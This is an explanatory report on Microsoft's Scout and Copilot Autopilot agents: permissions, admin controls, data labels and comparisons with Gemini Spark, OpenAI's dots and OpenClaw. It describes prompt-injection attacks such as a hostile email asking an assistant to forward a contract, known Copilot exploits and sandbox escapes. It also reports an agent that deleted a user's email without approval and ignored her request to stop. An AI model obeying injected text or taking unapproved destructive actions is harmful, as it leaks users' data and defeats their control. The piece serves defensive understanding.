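Applying Tom's rights would keep the plan from Tom, but a group thread needs a stricter rule. If Priya is allowed to open the plan and asks about it in the same thread, Autopilot could check her rights and post the answer where Tom can read it. The safe rule is to use only what everyone in the thread is allowed to open, but then one outsider would make Autopilot much less helpful to the other five people.

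Even a correct access check on the file might not protect its contents. If Autopilot worked on the plan with Dana on Monday, it may have saved a memory that the Leeds team is closing. When Tom asks about Leeds on Thursday, Autopilot could answer from that memory without opening the file, so SharePoint and OneDrive would have no request to check. The memory would need the same access restrictions as the file. A refusal can also reveal information. If Autopilot replies "I can't share the reorganisation plan", Tom learns that there is one.

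Quickenden writes that colleagues can interact with someone's Autopilot "if you wish", which suggests that Dana could keep hers out of conversations with Tom. He doesn't describe the setting, or say whether she could let Tom book a meeting through Autopilot without letting him ask about her files.

A company can test this before relying on it. Dana could put an invented code word in a file that only she may open and have Autopilot summarise the file. Tom could then ask Autopilot for the word, once in a private chat and once in a group. If Autopilot gives it to him, the company knows not to connect it to anything confidential. A refusal is weaker evidence, because the language model may later answer a differently worded question unless software outside the model enforces the rule.

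### Files that too many people can open

Microsoft says Scout can reach only what the user's account can reach. This is less reassuring if the account has too much access. Many employees can open files that nobody meant them to see, and they usually don't know it because they have never looked.

For example, a personnel manager might have saved a salary spreadsheet for two colleagues in 2022 on a SharePoint site that every employee can open. For four years nobody else came across it. Then an employee asks Scout what people at their level usually earn, and Scout's search finds the spreadsheet. The employee could have opened the file at any time, so Scout hasn't bypassed any permissions.

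The spreadsheet used to be private in practice because it was hard to find. An agent removes that protection because it searches by meaning and may run dozens of searches a day on the user's behalf. It could turn up the file even if the employee wasn't looking for salaries, for example when they ask for help preparing for a performance review.

Companies can reduce the problem by correcting permissions before they introduce an agent. Microsoft sells a tool for this, SharePoint Advanced Management. Microsoft's *Copilot Control System* lists the tool's functions as finding inactive sites, assigning owners to sites, preventing oversharing, restricting access, and monitoring which apps and agents use the content. Microsoft 365 customers together add 10 billion files a week, according to Spataro, so a large company can't review every file by hand. It makes sense to start with files about salaries,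 health and legal disputes, because they do the most harm if the wrong person reads them.

A company could keep an agent with its own account out of some of these files by giving it access to only a few chosen sites. But a site open to everyone in the directory may be open to the agent too. Tight restrictions also make an agent less useful, since it can't help much with a project if it can't see the files.

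### What an administrator had to do in June

Scout was off by default. Microsoft describes two "gates" that an organisation had to pass before anyone could sign in, made up of four requirements:

| Requirement | What it did |
|---|---|
| Frontier access | Let all users, or only chosen ones, have Microsoft's experimental products |
| Intune policy | Allowed sign-in to Scout on chosen computers |
| Attestation | Recorded that the organisation had opted in, knowing data could leave Microsoft 365 |
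| GitHub Copilot licences | Gave each user a way to pay for calls to the model |

The Frontier setting was the first gate, and the other three requirements were the second. The Frontier setting applied to people and the Intune policy to computers, so an administrator could limit a trial to certain people and certain computers. For example, an accountant in the trial could use Scout on a work laptop but not on a shared computer outside the pilot group.

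According to Microsoft's setup guide, the administrator created the Intune policy for Windows by downloading template files from GitHub, importing them, and enabling a setting called "Allow Clawpilot Frontier access". The setting still used Scout's internal name, Clawpilot. Macs needed a separate profile.

If a step was missing, the app installed normally, but sign-in failed without a clear explanation. Some users might instead see a waitlist screen, which could mislead them into thinking Microsoft would eventually let them in, when their own IT department had to change a setting.

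The attestation form didn't technically restrict what Scout could send, but it was useful because it made somebody in the organisation take responsibility for sending data outside Microsoft 365, for instance to GitHub. itelio's copy of the notice recommends that administrators first review Scout with their security and compliance colleagues, but the form would have taken effect without that review.

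These controls governed who could use Scout. Neither setup guide describes a central log of what Scout did after sign-in, so an administrator might have had to combine Microsoft 365's usual records with the history on the employee's computer.

### Removing access

An administrator could remove access to Scout by changing the Frontier setting to "No access" or disabling the Intune policy. Neither method was built for an emergency, since Microsoft warns that a change to the Frontier setting can take about three hours to spread, and each computer has to synchronise with Intune before a new policy takes effect. The guides cover only sign-in, so they leave it unclear whether Scout stops if the user is already signed in.

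Scout could send many bad emails in three hours. The person at the computer can send a message asking Scout to stop, but Scout handles messages in the order they arrive, so the request waits behind any earlier ones. If nobody is there, the administrator could revoke the employee's sign-ins, but this would also interrupt the employee's other work, which is the main practical drawback of letting an agent use an employee's login.

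Administrators manage Copilot Autopilot from its own page in the Microsoft 365 admin center. They can choose who has access and handle pending requests, but they have to set up usage-based billing first. Microsoft also gives them reports on spending, session trends, the most active groups and the most-used tools. These reports would help a manager decide whether Autopilot is worth its cost, but an investigator couldn't use a list of the most-used tools to find out who opened the reorganisation plan.

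Because Autopilot has its own identity, an administrator should be able to disable one employee's Autopilot without affecting the employee's own account. Microsoft hasn't explained how quickly this takes effect, what happens to a half-finished task, or what happens to an Autopilot when its user leaves the company. A forgotten agent with a working account and mailbox would be useful to an attacker, so employers should disable a departing employee's Autopilot on their last day.

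### Agent 365 and its 50 million agents

A company with 5,000 employees could soon have 5,000 Autopilots, as well as agents that its departments build or buy. Microsoft launched Agent 365 in May 2026 to keep track of them. Microsoft's *Stay in control as agents become part of everyday work* lists the parts of Agent 365: a registry of agents, a map of their activity and connections, and links to Microsoft's products for identity, security and data protection.

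At Ignite, Microsoft (2026) announced that Agent 365 could give Entra identities to agents from many more companies, including Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft planned to support all the listed platforms by the end of December. An administrator connects a platform once, and Agent 365 adds its agents to the registry with details such as their owners and tools. On some platforms, it also shows what people asked an agent to do, which the investigator in Dana's case would need to know, along with what the agent did and whether it succeeded.

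Microsoft also announced controls for agents that run on employees' own computers, as Scout did in June. The controls help a security team find these agents, contain them, and restrict a risky one "while preserving the employee's own access". The team then wouldn't have to lock out the employee, though Microsoft doesn't mention the June version of Scout when describing these controls.

According to Microsoft, organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May. That averages roughly eight million a month, too many for people to have reviewed each one carefully. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of these agents are active, how many existed before May, and how many were registered automatically when an administrator connected a platform. An abandoned agent could count as much as one that handles a bank's customers.

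The figure also isn't a count of paying customers. Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026) says every organisation with a Microsoft cloud subscription gets the basic functions, including agent identities and the inventory, at no extra charge. The figure isn't a count of Autopilots either, since they had only begun to reach customers on the day Microsoft published it.

The more advanced functions need a paid Agent 365 licence. Microsoft sells these per user, and each licence covers all the agents that person owns or manages. Licensing School notes that if an agent belongs to someone without a licence, its activity isn't entitled to Agent 365's protections. A company that licenses only half its staff could therefore see all its agents in the list but fully control only some of them.

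### The policy check in OpenClaw

Agent 365 is Microsoft's own product. For companies that run OpenClaw themselves, Microsoft promised in June to contribute a "policy conformance" check. OpenClaw now includes one, which OpenClaw's *Policy* describes as a plugin bundled with the software. The page doesn't credit Microsoft, but the plugin is very probably the promised contribution because it closely matches the launch post's description.

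A company writes its rules in a file called `policy.jsonc`. A rule might be that nobody may connect OpenClaw to the chat app Telegram, or that every tool must have a named owner and a risk rating. The plugin compares the rules with OpenClaw's current settings and lists any differences. Besides chat apps and tools, it covers the following:

- which AI models and MCP servers OpenClaw may use
- whether other machines can reach it over the network
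- what the agent may do in its workspace, and whether it runs in a sandbox
- how it handles data, passwords and keys

Each check leaves a record that includes several hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one character changes the code. OpenClaw's *Accept and watch policy state* describes one hash for the rules, one for the settings the plugin observed, and one for the problems it found. A final hash combines these with the overall result. The record also includes the time of the check, but the final hash leaves it out so that an unchanged installation always produces the same code.

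Suppose a company runs the check on Monday, finds no problems and saves the final hash. On Wednesday an employee connects Telegram. The next check produces a different hash, so the company can see that something has changed before anyone reads the details. A "watch" command repeats the check every two seconds by default. The sample record has no digital signature, so the company should keep its saved hash somewhere the employee can't edit. Otherwise someone could change the settings and replace the hash to match.

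The check covers settings, not behaviour. OpenClaw states that the plugin "does not enforce tool calls" while the agent is working, so if the rules allow email and the agent sends the payroll to a stranger, the installation still passes. The plugin also doesn't verify the separate stores where individual agents keep their credentials.

The OpenClaw command `openclaw agent exec` starts a run with its own temporary settings, which turn off the sandbox and let the agent run any command on the host machine. A clean result for the installation's normal settings presumably wouldn't apply to such a run, so a company that relies on the sandbox should also control who can use that command.

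## How Scout handles hostile content and confidential data

Permissions determine which files and mailboxes Scout can open, but they don't prevent it from following instructions it finds in them. Scout reads email from people its user has never met, and any of those emails may contain text written for an AI system. In a prompt injection attack, the language model treats such text as an instruction, which Scout can then carry out with the user's access.

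Suppose Dana asks Scout to summarise her unread email. One message, apparently from a supplier, ends with a paragraph asking any AI assistant that reads it to forward the latest contract to an outside address. Dana would ignore this request. The model probably will too, but if it doesn't, it has the tools to find and send the contract. Microsoft (2025) warns that such an attack could expose the user's data or lead to unintended actions with the user's credentials.

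Willison, the developer who traced OpenClaw's early history, uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. An attacker can trick such an agent into sending out private data, but the theft fails if any one of the three is missing. For example, a program that reads strangers' email but can't send anything can't leak a contract. Scout needs all three for ordinary office work. An attacker needs only Dana's email address to send her a malicious message, and with heartbeat on, Scout may read it while she is at lunch.

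Microsoft (2026) found ordinary businesses hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons so that a reader's assistant would remember the business as a trusted source.

### Why the model can't keep data and instructions apart

Programmers solved a similar problem in older software by writing database commands with a gap for a value such as a customer's name. The database never runs the text in the gap as a command, whatever characters it contains.

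A language model has no such gap, because it receives the system prompt, Dana's request and the supplier's email as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give Dana's words more weight than the email's. But the same network processes all of it, and any part can influence what the model writes next. Training gives the model a strong tendency to ignore instructions in emails, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

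Ignoring every instruction in an email wouldn't work either. If Dana types "Do what Anna asks in her last message", Scout should follow Anna's instructions, but not those of a customer she quotes. The model uses context to tell them apart, as a person would, so an attacker can try to mislead it with false context.

### The inbox incident and Microsoft's advice on OpenClaw

An agent can also ignore its owner's instructions when nobody is attacking it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how this happened after she connected OpenClaw to her inbox. She had told it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and the conversation grew too long for the model. OpenClaw then compacted the conversation, replacing older parts with a shorter summary,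 and lost her instruction to wait.

The agent began deleting email. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it didn't, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down.

Her safeguard failed because it was only a sentence in the conversation. If the program had required her to click before it deleted anything, what the model remembered wouldn't have mattered. Scout's approval prompts work this way for the actions they cover. Its cancel button is also part of the program, so it should be more dependable than a typed request to stop.

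Microsoft had published a security post called *Running OpenClaw safely* a few days earlier. The post recommended treating OpenClaw as untrusted code that holds lasting credentials, and keeping it off ordinary work computers. It advised companies that wanted to test OpenClaw to use a separate machine or virtual machine, with accounts created for the purpose and no sensitive data.

Scout's June preview met few of those conditions. It had approval prompts and administrator policies, but it ran on the employee's normal computer, signed in as the employee, and read the employee's real email. The advice was mostly about what an agent can reach if someone misleads it, so it applies to Scout even though the desktop app may have contained little or no OpenClaw code.

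Microsoft hasn't said that Scout's controls are a response to Yue's experience. Security specialists kept worrying about OpenClaw. In *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, Perry (2026) still saw major security challenges in November but accepted that the software was very useful.

### Scout's defences

Scout has several layers of protection against hostile content. Some are limits that software enforces, and others depend partly on how the model behaves.

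| Defence | What it can stop | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging outside content | The model mistaking an email for a request from the user | The model respecting the tag |
| Asking before acting | An email or post that the user didn't want | The user reading the prompt |
| Limiting destinations | Data going to a forbidden website or service | An administrator having set the limit |
| Sandboxing, in the cloud version | A hostile program reaching the rest of the computer | A sandbox without holes |

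According to Microsoft's FAQ, Scout first tags emails, web pages and Teams messages as external content and treats them "as data, not instructions". Software can attach the tag reliably because it can identify when a text came from the email tool. But the model then has to act on the tag, and no program can check the model's interpretation.

The FAQ's list doesn't mention files. If Dana saves a supplier's PDF in her workspace, Scout might treat it as one of her own documents, even though someone outside her company wrote it. The same risk applies to text from an MCP server, which could come from a public website or a customer's support ticket.

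Microsoft describes a technique called Spotlighting for its AI products in general, which sets untrusted text apart so the model can recognise it more easily. Microsoft 365 Copilot also uses classifiers, separate models that look for and block injected instructions. Microsoft's guides to Scout don't mention either by name, though the tagging sounds like a form of Spotlighting.

If the model follows instructions in a hostile email, the approval prompt should still appear before Scout sends anything. In the contract example, this would probably protect Dana, because she would see an unfamiliar address. She might miss it if the attacker used an address resembling a real supplier's, or if she had already clicked "Always allow" for a matching action. During heartbeat, Scout should skip the email.

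Asking for approval before sending a message doesn't protect against bad advice. A paragraph injected into something Scout reads could lead it to describe a poor supplier as the best of five. Scout wouldn't ask for approval, because it hasn't taken a sensitive action, and Dana might then choose that supplier herself.

The third defence limits where data can go. Microsoft promised in its launch post that agents could reach only "the resources and destinations you've approved". The June app worked differently, at least for websites. Sutheesh went through its settings and found that administrators could give Scout's browser a list of forbidden sites, which was empty by default. Unlike a list of approved sites, this lets through any site an administrator hasn't thought of. An attacker can register a new web address in minutes, so blocking well-known file-sharing services helps mainly against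 careless use.

Two other limits were off unless an administrator set them. The first kept Scout inside its workspace folder. Without it, Scout asked before accessing a file elsewhere, and the user could allow this once, for the session or permanently. The second restricted which outside MCP servers users could add. Sutheesh recommends both for a first trial and calls the workspace limit the most important policy for people who aren't developers. Microsoft had already switched off browser downloads and unrestricted file access from the browser.

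None of these settings limits who Scout can email. A company might want Scout to write freely to colleagues but never to an outside address. The guides to the June app don't describe such a rule, so the company has to rely on the approval prompt, perhaps along with its existing email filters.

The June desktop app ran commands directly on the user's computer, with no documented sandbox. In the cloud version, a sandbox can stop a malicious program from reading the rest of the machine. But a misled model could still leak mail without leaving the sandbox if it is allowed to read the mailbox and send messages.

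### Reading a confidential file

Data can also leak without an attacker, for example when an agent puts a salary figure in the wrong chat. Scout's main protection against such leaks is the sensitivity label, a mark such as "Confidential" on a file or email.

Suppose Dana asks Scout to read a redundancy budget labelled "Confidential". According to Microsoft's user guide, reading it raises the sensitivity level of the whole session, and the app displays the new level. Scout then won't write labelled content to unprotected destinations, such as Teams channels, plain text files and external tools. If Dana asks it to share the content, Scout reminds her of the level and asks her to confirm.

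Raising the session's level is sensible because a language model rarely copies text exactly. If Scout writes "Leeds loses 12 posts", that sentence may not appear in the budget, so a search for copied text would miss it. The session's level still shows that Scout has read something confidential.

An hour later, in the same session, Dana asks Scout to post the lunch menu in a Teams channel. The menu isn't labelled content, so Scout should post it, but Microsoft doesn't explain what checks that the post contains nothing from the budget. If software blocks every post from a raised session, the budget is safe, but the block is annoying and Dana will learn to start a new conversation. If the model does the checking, Scout is more convenient to use, but the protection is only as good as the model's judgement, which a hostile email may already have affected.

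The guide also leaves unclear how its two rules fit together. Posting the budget in a Teams channel counts as writing to an unprotected destination, which Scout refuses, but also as sharing classified content, which it allows after confirmation. A company should test this with a harmless labelled file before relying on either reading.

Microsoft warns in its FAQ that content Scout writes or changes may not inherit the label, and it advises users to label such documents before sharing them. If Dana's summary of the budget doesn't inherit the label and she forgets to add one, the Word file won't raise the level when Scout reads it in a new session next week. Scout may then post figures it would have held back on the first day.

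Scout sends the budget's text to the model through GitHub Copilot, and Microsoft's enforcement of sensitivity labels doesn't cover that processing either. If a company forbids sending such files outside Microsoft 365, an employee could break that rule just by asking Scout for a summary.

### What Purview adds

Companies define their labels in Purview, where they can also attach rules to them. One important kind is data loss prevention, which looks for sensitive material and blocks certain uses of it. In Copilot, such a rule can apply before the model reads a file. Microsoft says Copilot and agents then won't summarise the labelled file, though they can give the user a link to open it.

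This is stronger than tracking labels during a session, because the model can't leak a budget it never received, even if someone misleads it. But Dana has to read the budget herself. She may find that reasonable for files about redundancies, but not for the hundreds of files her company has labelled "Confidential" out of habit.

Purview can't protect an unlabelled file unless another rule recognises its contents. Copilot can read labels from the user's own organisation but not from others, so it may treat a partner's "Strictly confidential" contract as unlabelled.

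In its launch post, Microsoft wrote that Scout would enforce Purview's labels and data loss prevention rules "before anything is sent or written". That is hard to reconcile with the FAQ's warnings about GitHub Copilot and missing labels. As with Scout's identity, the post probably described the planned full product, so an administrator in June should have relied on the FAQ.

Microsoft has since extended Purview to more of its agents, though one product at a time. It documents Copilot Cowork separately from Copilot Chat because, it says, long tasks across several apps can lead to different behaviour and feature support. Hoitingh (2026), in *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview*, reported in November that data loss prevention was expanding to Cowork and that Purview now treated AI agents as insider risks. Companies normally use the term "insider risk" for employees who might steal or mishandle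 data. It fits agents quite well, because an agent that follows instructions in a hostile email is using access the company gave it.

### What changes with Copilot Autopilot

Microsoft promises access controls, approval guardrails and "supported information-protection and compliance capabilities" for Copilot Autopilot. The word "supported" leaves open which Purview functions work with Autopilot. Cowork is treated separately, which is a good reason not to assume that Autopilot has everything Copilot Chat has. Microsoft also hasn't said that the June app's rules on session levels and unprotected destinations apply to Autopilot.

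The move to the cloud removes one danger, because a hostile web page now opens on Autopilot's Remote Computer instead of in a browser on Dana's laptop. Autopilot can still reach her Microsoft 365 data, though, and work with local files if her employer allows it.

A company could use Autopilot's own mailbox to limit what the agent does, for example by preventing its account from writing to outside addresses. But if outsiders can write to that mailbox, they can get text to the agent without going through Dana's inbox, where she might have noticed it. Microsoft hasn't said whether the mailbox accepts outside email by default.

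### Flaws found in related products

The security flaws made public since June concern Microsoft's other AI products, and none of the reports cited here describes a successful attack on Scout or Copilot Autopilot. This is only mildly reassuring, because both have been available only to a limited group of early customers. Autopilot had been rolling out for less than three weeks by early December, so researchers have had little chance to examine it.

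The flaws in Copilot are relevant because it reads the same kinds of data. In June 2025 Fortune (2025) reported on EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Fortune described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but researchers kept finding others:

- In June 2026, Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, described a flaw that could have let an attacker steal data after a single click.
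- In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported on CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that involved planted memories. Microsoft had patched it.
- On 5 December, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported three similar methods under the name ReLeak, again with no click needed.

Sandboxes have failed too. Knight's *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (2026) describes how researchers at Rubrik Zero Labs used one Word document to escape Copilot's sandbox and get into Azure. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a flaw in Cowork that let a malicious skill send out any data the agent could reach. This flaw is a reason to read a downloaded skill before installing it.

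A case from 2025 shows how hard it is to fix such flaws permanently. The security company Zenity built a copy of a customer service agent made with Copilot Studio, and showed that a single email could make the copy send customer records to an attacker. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) called the findings sobering, although its author is usually suspicious of security companies' reports, which can be written to attract business. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and issued a fix within two months. Zenity wrote in an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance that its original attack no longer worked, but that the fix seemed to consist mainly of a classifier that recognised that attack. Such a filter may miss the next attack, whereas an agent that can't email outsiders is safe from this kind of theft even when the filter fails.

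### How often attacks succeed in tests

Microsoft hasn't published a success rate for attacks on Scout. Tests of other agents give a rough idea, but their results vary widely with the task and the attacker's persistence.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al.) describes a public competition in 2025 in which people made 1.8 million attempts to mislead 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 30. Many of the entrants were practised at this, so a random hostile email would probably succeed less often, but an attacker can choose how many times to try.

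Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that attacks can succeed much more often when repeated. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. With up to 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases, and still in 57.1% with safeguards. In a coding environment, none of the attacks worked even after 200 attempts.

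If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost always succeed. The reported rate is lower, which suggests that attacks kept failing in some situations however often they were repeated, but succeeded quickly in others. An average can therefore hide a few weak spots, and an attacker needs only one. The contrast with coding also matters for Scout because it uses both a command line and a browser. Scout's default model in June, Claude Opus 4.7, was newer than the one tested and may resist attacks better.

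Defences have improved. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that about 1% of attacks in its browser tests succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards, and said this was still a meaningful risk. Microsoft's researchers had earlier found that Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2% in their experiments.

Such figures depend on the attacks used in testing. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting's 2% is therefore best read as its performance against attackers who aren't trying to get around it.

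Microsoft doesn't claim that better models will solve the problem soon. In October 2026, Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions* reported on Microsoft's new guidance about the risks of agents that organisations treat as trusted. An employer trying out Scout's successor would be safest assuming that a hostile email will eventually get through to the model. A trial could start with employees who handle little confidential data and with software rules that stop the agent from writing to anyone outside the company.

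## How Scout differs from chat assistants and other agents

Microsoft sells other assistants that can read the same email and calendars as Scout. When it released the June preview, Microsoft published a seven-row table comparing Scout with Copilot Chat, mostly on what each could do on the user's computer. Unlike Chat, Scout could open local files, run shell commands and control a browser. Only one row was specifically about working unattended. Microsoft also called Scout "ideal for software development", although it had pitched Scout for meetings and deadlines in the launch post.

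That comparison leaves out Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for single delegated tasks. With Cowork added, the three products differ like this:

| | Copilot Chat | Copilot Cowork | Scout, June preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the work | A prompt | A task the user hands over | A prompt, or a time or condition the user has set |
| How long it lasts | One reply | Until the task is done | One run, which can repeat until the user switches it off |
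| What it can reach | Microsoft 365 data | Microsoft 365, including sending email and booking meetings | Microsoft 365, local files, the command line and a browser |
| What it keeps | Conversations and Copilot's memories | Conversations and the files it made | Conversations, its own memories and a log of background runs |
| Who checks the result | The user reads the reply and acts on it | The user approves messages and reviews the finished work | The user approves actions when present, or reads the log later |

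Copilot Autopilot changes the second row most, because it can work toward a goal for weeks. It has also moved to the cloud, so local files and commands, which dominated the June comparison, are much less important.

### A week with one project

Suppose Dana has to get a brochure to the printer by 5 PM on Friday. Tom has to send her the text by noon on Tuesday, and an outside photographer has to send her the pictures by Thursday morning. Tom misses his deadline. At 6 PM on Wednesday, the photographer emails to say the pictures will be a day late.

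On Monday, Dana asks Copilot Chat for a list of who owes what and when. The list is soon out of date, so she has to ask again. Asking twice a day makes ten prompts by Friday. Chat can draft a reminder to Tom, but Dana has to notice that she needs one. She learns about the pictures on Thursday morning, if she remembers to ask or reads her inbox.

Cowork does more with each request. On Monday Dana has it write a schedule, put the deadlines in everyone's calendar and message both contributors. She approves the invitations and messages, and the task is complete. Cowork doesn't monitor whether Tom's text arrives on Tuesday, so Dana has to notice that it's missing and delegate a second task. On Thursday she delegates a third, to rework the schedule around the late pictures.

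In the June version of Scout, Dana could write one automation that runs at 8 AM and 1 PM every weekday, compares new email with the schedule and reports anything late. At 1 PM on Tuesday, it reports that Tom's text is missing. It shouldn't send him a reminder under the stricter rules for background work, so Dana asks for one in the chat window and approves it. The 8 AM report on Thursday includes the photographer's email, which arrived 14 hours earlier. Dana would have found it just as early by asking Chat at 8 AM, but with Scout she doesn't have to remember to ask, as long as her computer is awake when the automation is due to run.

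With Autopilot, she would type the goal and approve a plan. If Autopilot works as Microsoft describes, it then follows up with Tom, reads the photographer's email and asks her to choose between older pictures and a later print date. She should still check what it has sent by midweek, because a badly worded reminder could annoy a photographer she needs.

### What chat assistants have gained

Microsoft has been merging Chat and Cowork, two of the products that the week above treats as separate. Home, the Copilot app's new starting page, became generally available on 17 November and has one prompt box for both. According to Microsoft's *Home* (2026), Copilot may recommend moving a complex request from Chat to Cowork. If the user agrees, it carries over the prompt and the relevant parts of the conversation. The two share a history, and both can create Word, Excel and PowerPoint files.

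Home also has Projects, which keep instructions, sources, chats and Cowork tasks together. Dana could add the brochure schedule to a project, and every new chat there would start with it. She wouldn't have to explain the job again, but Chat would still respond only when she asked.

OpenAI made a similar change to ChatGPT on 9 July, when it introduced ChatGPT Work. According to its release notes, Chat is for quick questions and Work is for completing tasks "end to end". Chat and Work conversations appear in one list.

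Google has added scheduled work to an ordinary chat assistant. Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* describes a switch in the main Gemini chat that changes it from "Chat" to "Tasks". Users can set a task to run at a certain time or when a condition is met, the same two triggers that Scout's automations had in June. In one of Google's examples, Gemini reads the past week's email every Monday at 9 AM, writes a prioritised to-do list and blocks out calendar time for focused work.

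At Build, Microsoft advertised blocking out time as one of Scout's jobs. Google offers Tasks free to adults in six countries, including the United States, India and Japan. Gemini can import skills written as `skill.md` files, so a Scout user's instructions for a weekly report might work in Gemini with few changes.

### Today

Microsoft has also given Copilot a way to start work without a prompt. The Today view in Home covers email, calendar, Teams, meetings and Cowork tasks. It picks out what needs the user's attention and prepares drafts and proposals, which the user can approve on the spot.

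In one respect this is more proactive than Scout was in June. Heartbeat did nothing until the user wrote a prompt for it, whereas Microsoft says Today requires "no prompting". On Thursday morning it might show Dana the photographer's email with a reply already written, even though she never told Copilot the brochure mattered.

The Today view has a narrower job than Autopilot. As Microsoft describes it, Today gives Dana a draft and leaves the next step to her. She hasn't given it a goal, so it might treat the photographer's email as one more message to answer and miss that the print date is now at risk. Autopilot is supposed to connect the email to the print date because she has told it what she wants by Friday.

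Few people can compare Scout with Today yet. Millward reported in September that Today would enter private preview in October and was also expected in Outlook and Teams. By mid-November, it was in private preview for Frontier customers in the Copilot app and Outlook, and Microsoft warned that the design could still change.

By December 2026, chat assistants had gained the memory, tools and schedules that once set always-on agents apart. Autopilot still differs in that it keeps working toward a goal between conversations, has its own cloud computer, and has an identity that colleagues can address. Most Microsoft customers can't use Autopilot, which Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) lists among the features that need Frontier access, an extra licence or both. Their practical choice is between Chat and Cowork, which now share a prompt box.

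### Always-on agents from other companies

Google announced Gemini Spark at its I/O conference in May, about two weeks before Microsoft announced Scout. Thurrott called the two very similar. They had similar aims but ran in different places. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* describes an agent on Google's servers that works "even when your laptop is closed", which Scout's June app couldn't do. Duke University (2026) reported that Google planned to add access to local files through its Mac app later in the summer. Microsoft started on the desktop and later moved to the cloud.

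Spark works with the user's own Gmail, Docs and Sheets. It also has its own email address, according to The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026), so a user can forward messages to it. The address doesn't give Spark a full identity. If Spark drafts a reply in Dana's Gmail account, the recipient still sees her name.

Spark's approval rule resembles Scout's. Duke University reports that Spark needs explicit confirmation before it finalises an email to an outsider or spends money. In the business version, each task runs on a temporary virtual machine that keeps no data for the next session, so a malicious file from one task can't remain on the machine for the next. Anything the agent needs to remember has to be stored elsewhere.

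Spark began as a consumer product for US subscribers to Google's most expensive plan. In July, Sharma (2026), in *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*, reported that Google was extending it to the cheaper Pro plan in the US and to Ultra subscribers worldwide, except in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria. Google's product names are hard to follow. The page on Tasks in Gemini doesn't mention Spark, though the two do much the same things, and in October Kurian (2026), in *Gemini at Work 2026*, introduced a "Gemini agent" for business customers.

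OpenAI's counterpart, dots, is newer and closer to Autopilot. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* appeared on 29 September, four days after Microsoft renamed Scout, and describes dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything". CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among the agents' tasks.

According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), OpenAI gives each of its agents, called dots, a browser and a computer in the cloud, and plugins link them to over 4,000 apps. People can reach a dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, so a company could keep Teams and still choose OpenAI's agent over Microsoft's. OpenAI is also bringing "specialist dots", which it makes for organisations, to Microsoft's Agent 365.

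OpenClaw's owner decides which machine it runs on and which accounts it uses. Shahine gave his family's agent its own email address, whereas Yue connected hers to her own inbox. Anyone can install OpenClaw, but the owner has to secure it. Quickenden reports that an OpenClaw Enterprise is in development, with auditing, sandboxing and separation between customers. In November it was still pre-1.0 software intended for internal pilots.

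Anthropic's closest product to Scout is Claude Cowork. When Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork in March 2026, it said it had worked closely with Anthropic to bring Claude Cowork's technology into Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Google Unveils Gemini Spark, a 24/7 Personal AI Agent at I/O 2026* (2026) describes Claude Cowork as running on the user's own machine, which was true in mid-2026. Like Scout's June app, it therefore had easy access to local files but depended on one computer.

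| Agent | Where it runs | Whose account it uses | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout, June preview | The user's computer | The employee's | US Frontier customers at launch |
| Copilot Autopilot | Microsoft's cloud, or also company-managed computers | Its own, with some access to the user's data | Frontier customers, since 17 November |
| Gemini Spark | Google's cloud | The user's Google account, plus an address for reaching the agent | Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in supported countries |
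| OpenAI's dots | OpenAI's cloud | Presumably the accounts the user connects | ChatGPT Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise users in eligible markets, gradually |
| OpenClaw | A machine the owner controls | Any the owner connects | Anyone |

The article about Spark argues that constant access to Gmail and Google's office software is an advantage competitors can't copy without a deal with Google. That is probably too strong, since OpenClaw's users were already connecting it to their own email. Built-in access does save setup, and an employer may trust it more than an outside company's connection. Microsoft has the same advantage with Outlook and Teams, but would lose much of it in a company that uses Gmail.

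### A new kind of product, or a chat assistant with a timer

Companies that sell always-on agents present them as a break from earlier AI tools. Google writes that Spark "fundamentally shifts AI from a reactive assistant" into an active partner. Quickenden has a similar view of Autopilot. He sees a progression from prompting an AI system, to delegating work to it, to giving it continuing responsibilities, and calls the last "a very different relationship with Copilot".

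A person using a chat assistant decides when to look into something, while an always-on agent selects what to bring to the person's attention. What the agent leaves out therefore matters as well as what it reports. If Autopilot doesn't mention the photographer, Dana may assume that all is well, but with Chat she would know that she hadn't asked.

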